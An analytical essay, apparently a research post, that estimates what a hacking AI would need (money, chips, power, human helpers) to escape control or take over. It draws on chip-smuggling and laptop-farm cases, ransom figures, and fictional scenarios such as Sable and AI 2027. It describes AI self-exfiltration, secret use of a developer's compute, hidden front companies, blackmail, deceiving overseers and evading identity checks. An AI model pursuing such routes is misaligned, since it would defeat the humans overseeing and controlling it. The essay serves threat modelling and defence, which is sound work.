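According to a statement quoted by WYSU (2025), even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". This is probably right about receiving the laptops, at least when employers insist on an American delivery address. It is less clear that someone always had to keep the laptops running in the US. Chapman shipped another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, so some workers evidently did their jobs using a machine near them.

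North Korea needed laptop hosts for many of its workers' jobs, but it didn't depend on Chapman in particular. The U.S. Department of Justice describes other laptop farms that helped workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies and earned the North Korean government over $5 million. One of the organisers, Kejia Wang of New Jersey, was sentenced to 108 months in prison. In a separate case in Tennessee, a judge sentenced Matthew Knoot to 18 months.

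### What the helpers knew

In each case, helpers took part for money, while sellers, employers and inspectors were deceived about who would use the machines.

| Case | Acting for profit | Deceived | Knowledge unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and linked charges | Hsu; allegedly Gong and Yuan | allegedly the chip sellers | warehouse workers |
| $2.5 billion server case | Sun; allegedly Liaw, Chang, brokers and the front company's executives | allegedly the compliance team | crew that set up the replicas, logistics firm |
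| Chapman | Chapman | employers | – |

Hsu admitted that he knowingly exported the chips, so nobody had tricked him into the crime. The Justice Department did not say in its account of his plea whether he knew who would finally use them. The inspectors in Yuan's case may have known the destination, since there would otherwise have been little point in telling them not to mention China.

Chapman pleaded guilty to wire fraud and identity theft, so she knew that the workers were deceiving their employers. She also knew that at least some of them were abroad, because she sent devices to them. Her plea doesn't by itself show that she knew from the start that they were North Korean. If she didn't know, payment was enough to get her to host machines for strangers she knew were lying, and if she did, it was enough even to get her to work for a hostile government.

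A hidden buyer does not always need so many knowing accomplices. The chip smugglers needed people to falsify documents and redirect shipments because the chips had to reach China. The US did not require a licence to send Malaysia or Singapore the kind of servers Lui allegedly bought, so a buyer willing to run them there would have to lie only about who was behind the company placing the order. The seller, the shipper and the technicians could then do ordinary, legal work without suspecting anything.

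Leasing can also separate a chip's user from its buyer. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Each additional company in the chain makes it harder for the manufacturer to know who is using its chips.

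At least one person would still have to sign for the front company, but that person might know little about the scheme. A recruiter who can hire a money mule as a "clearing agent" could presumably hire a company director with a similar story. None of the chip cases involved a front run entirely by people who believed it was genuine, so this is a guess.

### From a room of laptops to a data centre

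Prosecutors usually give the value of smuggled hardware, not the number of chips, but Lui's alleged purchase of 27 servers for $7.6 million allows a rough conversion. That is about $281,000 per server. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the price per chip is about $35,000, including its share of the server. The power estimates in the table assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and 50 watts per laptop.

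| | Approximate machines | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home | 90 laptops | 4.5 kilowatts |
| Lui's alleged order of 27 servers | 220 chips | 0.3 megawatts |
| Hao Global, $160 million | 4,500 chips | 6 megawatts |
| Alleged server scheme, $2.5 billion | 71,000 chips | 100 megawatts |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | 710,000 chips | 1,000 megawatts |

The last row shows roughly the scale of today's largest AI data centres. The figure for the $2.5 billion scheme is probably too high, because some of the servers may have held newer and more expensive chips. Hao Global's total includes chips that Hsu tried to export but may not have delivered.

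Chapman's laptops drew about as much power as two electric kettles, so an ordinary house could supply them. They provided almost no computing power for AI. The North Koreans wanted them for their location and their access to employers' systems. Her case shows that someone can be paid remotely to look after machines, but thousands of AI chips wouldn't fit in a spare room.

Six megawatts requires an industrial building with its own cooling and a large electricity connection. A gigawatt is enough for a city, and an operator would have to negotiate with a power company and probably with local officials to get it. These people could refuse or ask questions, and they would know that the site existed.

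The machines also need maintenance. If 5% of the chips failed each year and a technician took an hour to replace one, 4,500 chips would need about four replacements a week, which one part-time employee could handle. With 710,000 chips, there would be nearly 100 replacements a day, enough to occupy about 12 people full time every day of the year. Other staff would have to look after the power supply, cooling and network.

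Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are a poor investment because it doesn't service them. Its spokesman John Rizzo, quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, said the company does not provide "any support or repairs for restricted products". Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, since governments might otherwise impose stricter controls on its sales. Customers in China allegedly kept buying restricted servers on a huge scale, which would be odd if they couldn't keep them working. The lack of support probably makes the servers more expensive to run, but not useless.

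The guilty pleas show that hidden payments have bought a room of hosted laptops and the export of restricted chips, at most a few thousand of them in Hsu's case. Sun's plea makes the claim of tens of thousands of chips more credible, though the full $2.5 billion is still an allegation. None of these prosecutions shows anyone secretly running a large cluster of AI chips for an unknown principal. The Chinese customers may have divided the chips among many sites, and once the chips arrived, they could presumably run them openly, with ordinary staff and out of reach of American inspectors.

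An AI that wanted its own data centre could try to hide who controlled the company that owned it, though not the building itself, which would draw a gigawatt. Most of the staff would not need to know who was in control. But for as long as the AI used the building, the company would have to answer questions from suppliers, banks, tax authorities and employees without exposing the AI. By comparison, the alleged server scheme had to pass inspections for about two years, and it led to criminal charges.

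## What cyber-led takeover scenarios assume about money, servers and helpers

Anyone writing an AI takeover scenario has to explain how the AI gets from a computer network to control of the physical world. To do so, the AI needs money, chips and somebody to build things. In the most detailed published scenarios, people do much of this work, usually for pay or because the AI has convinced or deceived them, and less often out of fear. These scenarios show where their writers thought an AI would need help, though they can't show that it would succeed.

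### Where fictional AIs get their money and machines

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic releases to corporate customers. According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter guide to the book, copies of Sable on the customers' networks steal its weights from Galvanic, then obtain 2,000 GPUs through an unspecified mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing power diverted from existing server farms. Blackmail needs a frightened victim and bank fraud usually needs an account to receive the money, but diverting servers may not require anyone's cooperation.

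Sable later acquires many helpers. It takes remote freelance jobs, using AI-generated video in the interviews, and runs social media accounts through human proxies. It bribes researchers to reach biology labs, and an intermediary puts advanced robots in a remote barn for it. Sable designs the virus it releases so that it can choose whom to save, because it still needs people to maintain its data centres. Robots replace those people as they die.

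AI 2027, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. One of its early models, Agent-2, could probably hack into AI servers and hide copies of itself there if it escaped, but it is unclear how well it would do over the following weeks. Agent-4, a much stronger and misaligned model, never tries to escape, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility. It designs a successor, Agent-5, which becomes an adviser to most of the US government.

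In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing China, Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into new factories. Workers earn very high salaries to build them, following instructions that Agent-5 gives through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The people who finance and build Agent-5's power base think they are making a good investment or doing a well-paid job. Agent-5 might also blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught.

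In a variant, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, AIs spread outside any company's control. People release many of them on purpose, with some cryptocurrency to start with. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, and 70% of them focus on earning money, legally or illegally, mostly to pay for more computing power. When governments require strict identity checks for cloud customers, many of the AIs get around the checks by hacking or by getting people's help through "payment, persuasion, deception, or coercion".

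*What if Agent-4 breaks out*, by the same writer, compares several other stories. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI called U3 tricks scientists into testing a biological weapon that they believe is a step towards curing Alzheimer's disease. It also vaccinates criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate, and they help it rebuild industry after the weapon's release. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI called ALICE uses scams, threats and attacks on infrastructure, then takes its demands to the US president. Clippy, the AI in *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, raises money with a cryptocurrency scheme, passes identity checks easily and hijacks a billion devices through one software flaw.

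| AI | Money | Computing power | Physical work | What moves the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | theft, fraud, blackmail, freelance jobs | diverted or illicitly funded GPUs | intermediaries and lab staff, then robots | payment, deception, fear |
| Agent-5 | investors and government | its developer's data centres | well-paid workers, then robots | persuasion, payment |
| AIs in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* | jobs, crime, gifts from their releasers | mostly rented cloud servers | little | all four |
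| U3 | – | its developer's machines, plus escaped copies | scientists, criminal groups, cults, robots | deception, manipulation |
| ALICE | scams, demands on government | demands on government | demands on government | deception, fear |
| Clippy | cryptocurrency scheme | a billion hijacked devices | advanced robotics, nanomachines | people mostly absent |

Clippy comes closest to doing without people, but it also relies on some of the strongest technical assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Sable's methods are illustrations and that only the ending is a prediction. Showing that one of Sable's routes to 2,000 GPUs would fail therefore doesn't refute them, since they expect a smarter opponent to find another. Blocking something that every route relies on would matter, but no single human decision is common to all four of Sable's routes.

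### What a year of ransoms would rent

Ransom payments give a rough idea of how much computing power crime could pay for. A year has 8,760 hours, so if an AI processor rents for *p* dollars an hour, a sum *M* rents

***M* / (8,760 × *p*)**

processors for a year. At an assumed $2 an hour, 1,000 processors cost about $17.5 million a year. The real price varies with the chip and the contract. Palisade's researchers put a GPU that can run small models at $1 to $2 an hour.

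The $820 million in ransom payments that Chainalysis traced for 2025 would pay for about 47,000 processors for a year at $2 an hour each. If the total reaches $900 million, as the firm expects, it would pay for about 51,000. Cryptocurrency theft brings in more than ransom. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports that thieves took over $3.4 billion in 2025 and about 59% of it went to North Korea.

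| Price per processor-hour | Processors for a year from $820 million in ransoms | Processors for a year from $3.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 94,000 | 388,000 |
| $2 | 47,000 | 194,000 |
| $4 | 23,000 | 97,000 |
| $10 | 9,400 | 39,000 |

Renting Sable's 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $35 million a year, or 4% of the $820 million ransom total. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for its first big test, about four times as many as the ransom total would cover for a year at that price. A one-gigawatt data centre, with roughly 710,000 chips on the earlier estimate, has 15 times as many as the ransom total would cover. To rent 200,000 GPUs for a year with $820 million, an AI would need a price of 47 cents an hour each.

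But Sable's test lasts only 16 hours. Running 200,000 processors for that long takes 3.2 million processor-hours, or $6.4 million at $2 each, which a single successful extortion group could afford. Finding a seller would be much harder, because few firms have that many linked processors, and fewer would rent them all to a stranger.

How much this matters depends on how the AI works. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of Sable as a single mind that performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. In its video retelling, AI in Context made Sable many separate copies instead, to keep it closer to current models. Separate copies can each rent a few processors, spread across many small sellers, so no single firm could stop them all.

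The ransom calculation also assumes that one AI collects everything all the gangs earned and pays nothing to launder it. If launderers kept 30%, the 47,000 processors would fall to 33,000. But an AI could extort more victims than today's gangs have time for, and could also do honest work.

### Survival, growth and decisive power

A few thousand processors would be plenty for some purposes and far too few for others. An AI *survives* if some of its copies keep running while people try to remove them. It *grows* if it gains money and computing power faster than it loses them. It has *decisive power* if it can get its way even when governments and most other people resist.

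An AI needs little money to keep a copy of itself running. A copy that needs eight processors costs about $140,000 a year at $2 per processor-hour, and three thefts of the median size in the smart-contract data would cover that. The AI could rent from hosts that don't check identity or run on stolen machines, so it needs no particular person's agreement. It does have to prevent anyone from finding all the copies at once. Splitting the copies into separate groups helps, because investigators who find one group may learn nothing about the rest, but each group adds accounts and servers that somebody might notice.

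A rogue AI can fund its own growth only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a copy that pays $16 an hour for its eight processors earns $40 an hour as a freelance programmer. The remaining $24 would rent enough processors for another copy and a half. At those rates, the AI could keep multiplying without stealing anything, as long as it could find customers. But anyone can rent an AI model to do the same work, and that competition would push pay down towards the cost of the processors. A rogue AI would then make a good profit only if it were better than the models others could rent, or if it didn't pay for its processors.

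The AI population in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* would be hard to fund with crime at its present scale. It grows from 100,000 copies to about a million between November 2026 and April 2027. If each copy had its own processor, a million would cost $17.5 billion a year, 21 times the ransom total for 2025. Copies can share processors, so the bill might be much lower. Even at that population, the scenario's AIs lack the computing power to improve themselves much, and they stay well behind the AI companies' best models. Adding copies doesn't make an AI more capable. For that, it probably needs bulk access to advanced chips, and identity checks, currency brokers and the few firms with large clusters can all get in its way when it tries to obtain them.

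To gain decisive power, an AI needs things that are hard to buy with hidden payments. In AI 2027, special economic zones, where governments have waived the usual rules, produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Officials have to approve the zones, investors have to pay for them and workers have to staff them. Sable depends on people to run power stations and data centres, and Clippy would too until its machines could replace those people.

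Destroying things takes far fewer helpers than building them. Sable, U3 and the AI that takes over at the end of AI 2027 all use biological weapons, and a few deceived or bribed people might be enough help for such an attack to remove most human opposition. But an AI that still depended on human workers for electricity and spare parts would lose both if it killed them, which is why Sable spares some people and the AI in AI 2027 waits until it has robots. This dependence protects people only while it lasts, and only from an AI that is trying to keep running.

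### Can people stop a hacking AI by refusing?

The earlier cases of frozen coins, seized servers and intercepted chips suggest an optimistic argument:

1. Access to computers gives an AI little power until it turns the access into money, computing power or hardware.
2. Doing that on a large scale takes people.
3. Those people can refuse, or governments can make them refuse.
4. Refusal can therefore stop an AI whose main strength is hacking.

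The fictional governments in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* act on this argument when they require cloud firms to check their customers and, in many countries, make it a crime to help a rogue AI. Some evidence suggests that pressure on helpers works against human criminals. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable* reports Chainalysis's view that action against services such as hosting has raised attackers' costs. The argument is strongest for hardware, since nobody can obtain and run 100,000 chips without sellers, shippers and a power company.

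The third premise is the weak one, because people refuse only if they know what they are dealing with and have a reason to object. In the same scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run enormous workloads, and realises the customer may be a highly capable AI. Reporting it would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or a dishonest employee, copies the AI's weights and sells access to them. The episode is fictional, but MaxiDed's staff and the Dutch hosting company also kept serving customers they had reason to suspect.

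A seller who refuses may only send the AI to a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis's finding that Chinese-language laundering networks used nearly 1,800 active wallets in 2025, up from a handful a few years earlier. One launderer may control many wallets, so there may be far fewer sellers than wallets, but there are clearly plenty of sellers. Refusal is much more likely to work when an AI needs something that only a few firms or governments can supply. Such a refusal could slow the AI's growth and might deny it decisive power, but it probably couldn't prevent a few copies from surviving.

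### Does it help to be hard to persuade?

On a more pessimistic view, the AI needs people, but good judgement would not make them refuse. Ransomware victims pay because they are afraid. Launderers, hosts and smugglers help for money, and a customer who hires a freelancer wants the work done. None of them has to sympathise with the AI's goals or even know that an AI is involved. If this view is right, making people harder to persuade would not protect anyone.

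Better critical thinking would not have changed the incentives of Christina Chapman, who ran the laptop farm. Sable's freelance clients are a less obvious example of the same problem. A client who pays $500 for working software gets what he paid for, and would lose nothing by learning the truth unless he objected to paying an AI. He was careless about who he hired, and the remedy for that is an identity check.

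But fear and greed also depend on beliefs. WannaCry's victims doubted that paying would help, and a money mule with savings would stop if he knew he would have to repay the money. Scepticism therefore protects people who would stop if they learned the truth, but not those who already know it and don't care.

Persuasion also matters more as the stakes rise. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets its power from politicians, officers and executives who trust its advice, so a few sceptics among them might do more to hinder such an AI than a million sceptical bank customers. AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The project's summary says wide deployment is easy to obtain because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways."

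### What theft can replace

The third argument is that an AI could do without human helpers. It can steal cryptocurrency from a faulty program without anyone approving the transfer, and it can take over machines without their owners' consent. If the stolen cryptocurrency and machines are enough for everything else it needs, it doesn't depend on anyone who could refuse to help.

Poly Network and the 2026 replication experiments are good evidence for the first two premises. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) adds that the results may be hard to undo. In its example, an agent told to increase its holdings decides to launch a pyramid scheme built on a smart contract, which could be technically difficult to dismantle. Such a scheme can run without human staff, but it earns money only if people invest in it expecting a profit.

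The argument fails mainly because stolen coins and machines are not enough for large-scale growth. If each of Clippy's billion devices has a hundredth of the power of a data-centre processor, and splitting one large model among them over the internet wastes 99.9% of that power, together they would do the work of 10,000 processors. That is useful, but less than a quarter of the number Clippy could rent with the ransoms. The result depends almost entirely on the waste. If only 90% were wasted, the same devices would match a million processors, more than the largest data centres have today. Clippy's rise therefore depends as much on a very efficient way to train across scattered machines as on its skill at hacking.

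*AI and Leviathan*, another of the stories in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, has a similar starting point but a very different ending. Weak AIs infect computers around the world but don't take over. Online platforms restrict access to keep bots out, and governments nationalise computing and telecommunications.

If theft does replace helpers at some stage, defenders have to protect the machines themselves. Software updates can do this whether or not a machine's owner is easy to bribe, frighten or deceive. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a great effort to improve the internet's security could make it harder for an AI to hide code there, though they expect such measures to make the world only a little safer.

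### An AI that already has the hardware

All three arguments assume that the AI starts outside its developer's systems and has to obtain computers. An AI inside those systems is already running on some of the best hardware in the world, and the developer pays for the electricity, repairs and next batch of chips. Such an AI could do without ransom money, launderers and outside server hosts.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, distinguishes three ways for such an AI to escape control:

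- **Partial subversion**: the AI controls enough computing power to run work that nobody monitors. People either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely.
- **Full subversion**: the AI controls a whole cluster, including the controls that switch it on and off, so people can stop it only by physically altering the equipment.
- **Self-exfiltration**: the AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

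Only the third takes the AI outside, where it would need other servers to run on. Partial subversion could be worth more than most of the crimes described so far. An AI that secretly used 1% of a 710,000-chip data centre would have 7,100 chips, over three times as many as Sable's outside cluster. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost $124 million a year.

An AI could have a motive to take extra computing power without planning to seize control, because, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains, developers train their AIs to be very aggressive about solving problems by whatever means they can find.

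People can still refuse in this situation, but now they are the ones overseeing the AI. In AI 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain and ask an oversight committee of company and government representatives to stop using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision. Those ten people are a much tighter chokepoint than any hosting firm or currency broker, and they have evidence of a problem.

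After full subversion, only people who can reach the equipment, such as technicians and power company staff, could still shut down the data centre. They could cut the electricity even if no command worked. But somebody would first have to convince them to shut down something extremely valuable, while the AI might be giving its operators reasons not to.

### When software makes the decision

Better AI weakens the premise that large projects need people. Both U3 and Clippy have advanced robots by the time they attack, and an AI with a robot that can replace a failed chip doesn't need a technician, who could refuse, for that job. How much the premise weakens depends on how quickly robots improve and who controls the factories that make them. The first large robot factories will presumably need human builders, as they do in AI 2027.

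A more capable AI would also be better at extortion and deception. It could negotiate with thousands of victims at once, reliably deliver the decryption keys they paid for and keep the paperwork of a hundred front companies consistent. It would find more software flaws to exploit, but defenders would have similar tools. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, AI companies help governments hunt the rogue AIs, starting with the most harmful. Many of those fail to hide their activity and are shut down, but the total number of rogue AIs keeps growing.

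Firms may also let AI agents make the decisions that now give people a chance to refuse. A hosting company could let an agent approve customers and answer complaints, and a bank could let one release payments. An intruder who got past the agent would then have bypassed the humans. But an agent has some advantages over an employee in these roles, because it can examine every order, doesn't get bored, and can't use a bribe the way an employee can.

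If many firms use the same agent, they will tend to make the same decisions. Suppose ten hosts each have a 90% chance of turning away a disguised AI. If their checks are independent, the AI has a 65% chance of getting past at least one, which may be all it needs. If all ten use an identical agent that always gives the same answer, the chance is only 10%. The shared agent makes the AI's first attempt less likely to succeed, but a disguise that fools it works on all ten hosts, and the AI can keep trying new disguises.

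The shared agent offers no protection if it is misaligned. Sable's copies work inside the companies that bought access to it, and they coordinate with each other. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. In both stories, the firm relies on the AI to stop intruders when the AI is itself the intruder. A person who can overrule the agent would help only if they learned what it was doing from another source.
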